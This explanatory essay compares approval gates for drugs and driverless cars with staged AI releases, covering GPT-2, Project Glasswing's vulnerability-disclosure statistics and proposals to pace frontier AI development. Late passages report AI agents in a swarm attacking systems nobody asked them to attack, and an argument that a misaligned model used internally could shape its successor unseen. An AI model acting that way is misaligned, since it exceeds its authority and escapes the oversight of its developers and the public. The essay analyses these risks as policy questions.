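Drug trials show the general form of a permission gate more clearly than driverless cars do. A company usually tests a new drug first on a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose, then on up to several hundred patients, and then on as many as several thousand, comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial or refuse approval, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Congress strengthened the system in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. Drug regulation combines defined stages, a required measurement and the power to refuse. California's system for driverless cars has the stages and the power, but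 its measurement is weaker because nobody randomly assigns some streets to driverless cars and others to human drivers.

### What gates cost and what they miss

If a new technology is safer than the old one, delaying it leads to more injuries. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If Waymo would have driven half a million miles a week in its newest areas during the 28 weeks the commission spent on the application, the wait would have led to about 43 more injury crashes. Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that holding driverless cars back until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades.

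Some of that 28-week delay was avoidable. Commission staff had good questions about children riding alone and about major disruptions, but they took three months to ask Waymo. Waymo answered in two weeks, and approval took another three months.

Approval requirements can also protect companies that have already met them. The 50,000-mile test requirement is not much of a barrier, since 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet it in 25 days. A newcomer may find the paperwork harder, because the safety case has to cover at least 14 areas and seven kinds of change to a service need a new approval. Older businesses may also want the regulator to refuse approval for their own reasons. San Diego's taxi committee asked the commission to refuse Waymo's expansion partly to save drivers' jobs, and the commission ruled that this concern was outside the scope of the decision.

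It gave the same answer to San Diego's transit agency, which feared that stalled cars would block buses and trams. The agency pointed to the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo cars stopped around the city. Several hundred cars stuck at dark traffic lights can stop a bus network, but a small trial has too few cars to reveal this harm.

Before allowing the next step, a regulator checks only what its rules cover, and changing the rules takes time. San Francisco asked for data on unplanned stops in January 2023, but the DMV's rules didn't cover immobilised vehicles until April 2026. By then Waymo had expanded to Los Angeles and San José. National monitoring is weaker. IIHS concluded that the federal system couldn't adequately track a large-scale expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers*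 (2026).

### Gates for general AI models

Requiring approval for each step of a general AI model's rollout would be harder. A driverless car only drives, so officials can count its injuries per mile. People use a general model to write software, answer medical questions and have company when they're lonely, and no single measurement covers all of those uses. A permit can limit a car to certain streets, but a developer has much less control over what people use a model for. California's police can impound a car that operates under a suspended permit, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

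Rare failures cause the same statistical problem for AI models as for cars. To be 95% confident that a model fails dangerously less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million representative trials without such a failure. Waiting for evidence from real use, as California does, is reasonable when a failure injures one person, but not when the first failure could kill thousands.

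Regulators can more easily require approval for particular uses of AI. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by 2025, although most makers only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A regulator could also test a general model for a few specific dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and block its release if it failed. Those tests would not cover most diffuse harms, including emotional dependence and the loss of entry-level jobs.

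The United States so far has only parts of a system in which a regulator can stop the next step of a rollout. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026 the federal government showed that it could force a model off the market, but it had not published a set of rollout stages or a test for moving from one to the next.

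Three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the closest to California's system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
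- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill with requirements that varied with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what it had to show.
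- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluators inside a company could help with the problem the DMV had with Cruise, when officials depended on the company to tell them what its car had done. They could also see how a company uses a powerful model internally, which a check at release would not cover. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

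California passed its law on driverless cars in 2012, more than ten years before Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, so its officials could require approval for each step before any company had passengers to lose. Congress, by contrast, would be regulating AI companies whose products hundreds of millions of people already use. But if a regulator blocked only the next model, those people could keep using the current one.

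## Staged release of AI models from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI developers have sometimes held back a new model even though no regulator required it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued text users gave it, and Anthropic did so in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Both companies hoped the delay would give others time to prepare, and both published figures on what happened during it.

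### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI made GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers in a model that are set during training. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's account of the process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped that the delay had given researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become a little more skeptical of what they read.

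During those months OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but nobody seemed to be writing the code to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the first release had prompted most of this talk. They couldn't say much about governments or professional criminals, who don't plan their operations on public forums, but they knew several governments had experimented with language models.

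OpenAI also trained software to recognise GPT-2's writing, and it was right about 95% of the time in a test where half of the texts came from the full GPT-2 model. On a real website that share would probably be much lower, which would make the software much less useful. If GPT-2 wrote 1 post in 100 and the software were right 95% of the time on both kinds of text, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 by GPT-2 and 495 of the 9,900 by people. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's.

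Detection also got harder with each step. A simpler detector had an accuracy of 88% on the smallest version and 74% on the largest.

Four universities and research centres got early access to study GPT-2. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had it continue a *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they found them credible. People found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real articles. A follow-up without the hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the second- and third-largest. OpenAI therefore had some reason to expect that releasing the largest version would change little, which is how staged release is meant to work.

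OpenAI didn't fully control how long the delay lasted. A student at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November OpenAI thought withholding the full model would no longer stop a motivated person. A later staged release ended even sooner. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

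OpenAI now considers its decision to withhold GPT-2 overly cautious. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and later led policy research at OpenAI, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the staged release was already an example of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what was known at the time.

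Brundage's version fits the 2019 report better, since OpenAI did use what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the caution was excessive. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm however OpenAI released it, but the company couldn't have been sure of that in February 2019. The nine months were also a poor guide to the next model, GPT-3, because OpenAI had mostly looked for disinformation and people misused GPT-3 in many other ways.

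### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay between the most advanced models and the ones anybody can get. During that time, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The idea depends on how costs change. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but reproducing a given ability quickly gets cheaper. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years. A government can keep track of the few companies that build the most advanced systems, but to keep one ability away from everyone, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more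 people as that ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until officials have to inspect anyone with a large enough plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing the models and building in safeguards. She thinks these measures can't work indefinitely without becoming very invasive, but accepts limited versions of them to gain time. A buffer gets longer if a capability spreads later or if people foresee it earlier. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

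Toner suggests large preparatory projects, such as retraining the people who run power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch. Whether a one-year buffer is long enough depends on whether the work takes ten months or five years. Toner admits that AI progress may be too fast for this approach to work, especially if several new threats arrive together. She is also much less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control, since people have long experience with the misuse of tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

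### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a very similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

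The forecast may have been generous. The UK's AI Security Institute has since rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about the same level as Mythos Preview on its cybersecurity tests, although GPT-5.5 has safeguards, so it isn't a model that anyone can use for anything.

Besides giving partners access, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The model lists possible flaws, and an outside security firm usually checks whether each one is real and how serious it is. The project's maintainers then receive a private report and write a patch, which users still have to install. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner.

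By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low count. Most of the reports were still within their 90-day window, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and open-source maintainers already had more work than they could handle. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The company had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

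Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single version, Firefox 150, included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Two versions earlier, an older Claude model had led to 22 fixes. Firefox is open-source too, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it and decides when to release updates. The 271 fixes are more than three times the number of serious flaws fixed by all the other projects together, but the counts aren't directly comparable because not all 271 flaws would have been dangerous by themselves.

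Businesses also patched their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for corporate customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, even though it ran on a weaker model that was already public. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers controlled the code they were repairing, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

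Volunteers and companies had these tools at about the same time, so the length of the buffer can't explain the difference between them. The flaws also differed, and some of the businesses' flaws may have been trivial. But the most likely explanation is that Mozilla and the businesses had people whose job was to fix them.

### How many flaws got fixed

In November the security company VulnCheck called Glasswing's findings "underwhelming". Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found 37,966 flaws and marked only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) said that it had reported 5,087 flaws and that maintainers had patched 629 (12%). Both sets of figures come from Anthropic's data for 2 November.

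Much of the gap comes from what the larger number in each pair counts. The 37,966 candidates are all the crashes and suspected flaws that Claude models listed, before anyone checked them. Maintainers can't respond to a report they haven't received, so the 5,087 is a better basis for judging them. The 37,966 is still useful for judging the whole project, because attackers can exploit a real flaw on Anthropic's list as easily as one in a maintainer's inbox.

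Counts of fixed flaws also differ. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that the count of 217 covers flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear once there is a fix.

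KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and so has a reason to question a rival source. Anthropic also has a reason to make its model look useful. Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed privately in their own products. In May Anthropic said partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the private part of the project may well be larger than the public part. Outsiders can't check how many of those flaws the partners have fixed.

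Readers can at least compare Anthropic's figures for open-source software over time. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for 22 May, covering flaws of every severity, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
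| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Maintainers patched flaws faster than they had in the spring, but reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Fixing them within one year would take about 12 patches a day.

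The backlog is probably smaller than it looks, because not every report describes a flaw that needs fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six more were of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real is hard to reconcile with the curl results, but that rate covers only the 6,376 candidates that security firms had checked, and it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

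The 90-day window no longer explains much of the shortfall, because by November it had closed for every flaw reported in May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported as of May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

KIberblick runs its own scanning project and says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws. It checks each flaw and includes evidence that a maintainer can follow. A project this small can choose easy cases, and KIberblick is judging its own work, but the result suggests maintainers will fix flaws if the reports are good and there aren't too many of them. Sending unchecked reports moves the checking from Anthropic to volunteers, although many of them had asked to receive everything.

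Some volunteers temporarily stopped handling security flaws. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused this work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up during the break and that September was still the foundation's busiest month so far, with 34 published flaws.

In August, Anthropic responded to the backlog by putting $35 million of Claude credits into a fund for open-source security, including grants for patching, TNW (2026) reported. Claude can draft a patch, but a person still has to review it. Anthropic also widened access that month by starting to run its scanning tool for businesses on Mythos 5, a newer model. Customers see a list of flaws in their own code but don't get direct access to the model, according to SecurityWeek. This lets more defenders benefit from the model without making the same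 ability available to attackers.

### Attacks that autumn

AI-assisted attacks increased while the patches piled up. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). Investigators think many of these breaches involved AI.

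The rise does not show that Glasswing failed, or that Glasswing caused it. The British agency said that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Holding back Mythos Preview couldn't have prevented that. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. More attacks might also have succeeded without the 629 patches and the partners' private fixes.

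VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous. But attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders had fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

The time between a patch and an attack seems to be shrinking. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents can work from public clues about a flaw, so keeping it secret until it is fixed is less effective and developers have to publish fixes faster. Users also have to install those fixes faster, and Anthropic's count of patched flaws doesn't show whether they have.

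A single alarming flaw can get a much quicker response than thousands of ordinary ones. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and several large organisations temporarily limited access to their sites while they responded. Five days later attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Everyone knew what to fix and how urgent it was, whereas a volunteer with forty unverified reports knows neither.

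### Delaying the release or the model

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since 24 February, six weeks before Glasswing began. In June, a writer at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argued that such internal use can make delaying a public release harmful. The essay, *Beware delaying public deployment*, is mainly about AI seizing power for itself or for a small group of people.

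The writer argues that companies use their best models to help build the next ones, so a model with bad aims that takes over this work can shape its successor long before the public sees either. A safety check at public release then comes too late. Meanwhile, politicians and outside researchers know only the older, weaker models, so they may not understand what is happening inside the company or how urgent it is. The writer also thinks that giving access to selected partners, as Glasswing did, misses most of the benefits of a full release.

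Simple arithmetic shows why the gap could matter more as AI speeds up. If a company's models improve at a rate r and it releases each one after a delay D, the difference between its internal and public models is

gap = r × D

If a company delays each release by four months, doubling its rate of progress doubles the gap, even though the delay hasn't changed. The company could restore the old gap by releasing models after two months, but that would halve the time defenders have. It could also keep the four-month delay and slow its progress.

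*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and perhaps for longer in biology, where defending against an attack is harder than in computing. It also accepts that public models help competitors with their own AI research, which may be the largest drawback of releasing them. The writer would still have released Mythos soon after training, on the grounds that it didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That standard leaves out a lot of harm short of catastrophe. For example, the maintainers who couldn't keep up with Anthropic's reports would have had to deal with attackers using the same model.

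This argument and Toner's conflict less than they seem to. Toner wants defenders to have good models before criminals do, and she says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. The AI Futures writer worries mostly about takeover and recommends slowing development and internal use as well as public release. A company that slowed all three could keep the buffer without its own models getting so far ahead.

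In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. They said competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

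Dario Amodei signed too, and used the phrase in his essay that September. He had become convinced that development itself had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident did little damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm could do far more within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

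In his November essay, Amodei also proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Unlike a delayed public release, this would restrict what the company does with the model internally. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

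### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for a law. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

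The AI Futures Project's model predicts a much smaller effect, with the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is far below six weeks because only the pretraining run stopped. Anthropic's researchers could still improve their methods and run smaller experiments, so they still make much of the progress they would have made in those weeks.

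As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Each wait is shorter than six weeks, but it recurs with every new frontier model.

| Measure | Forecast median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
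| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3½–5 months for nearly all office work |

The forecasts for the two waiting periods assume that the waiting periods continue throughout rapid progress. The forecast for the longer waiting period also assumes that it covers every small improvement from January 2027. All the forecasts are very uncertain. They come from a model of how AI might automate its own development, which nobody can yet check against events. The group that produced them wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

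A median of two to three days also doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better protection against theft could keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands for much longer than that. But people outside the company get very little extra time. At the rate from May to November, in two to three days open-source maintainers could patch between six and ten of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

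Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause could lengthen the adaptation buffer, but it could also widen the gap that worried the AI Futures writer. Staff may use a new model for capabilities research after 14 days, while the public has to wait until the filters are ready.

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.
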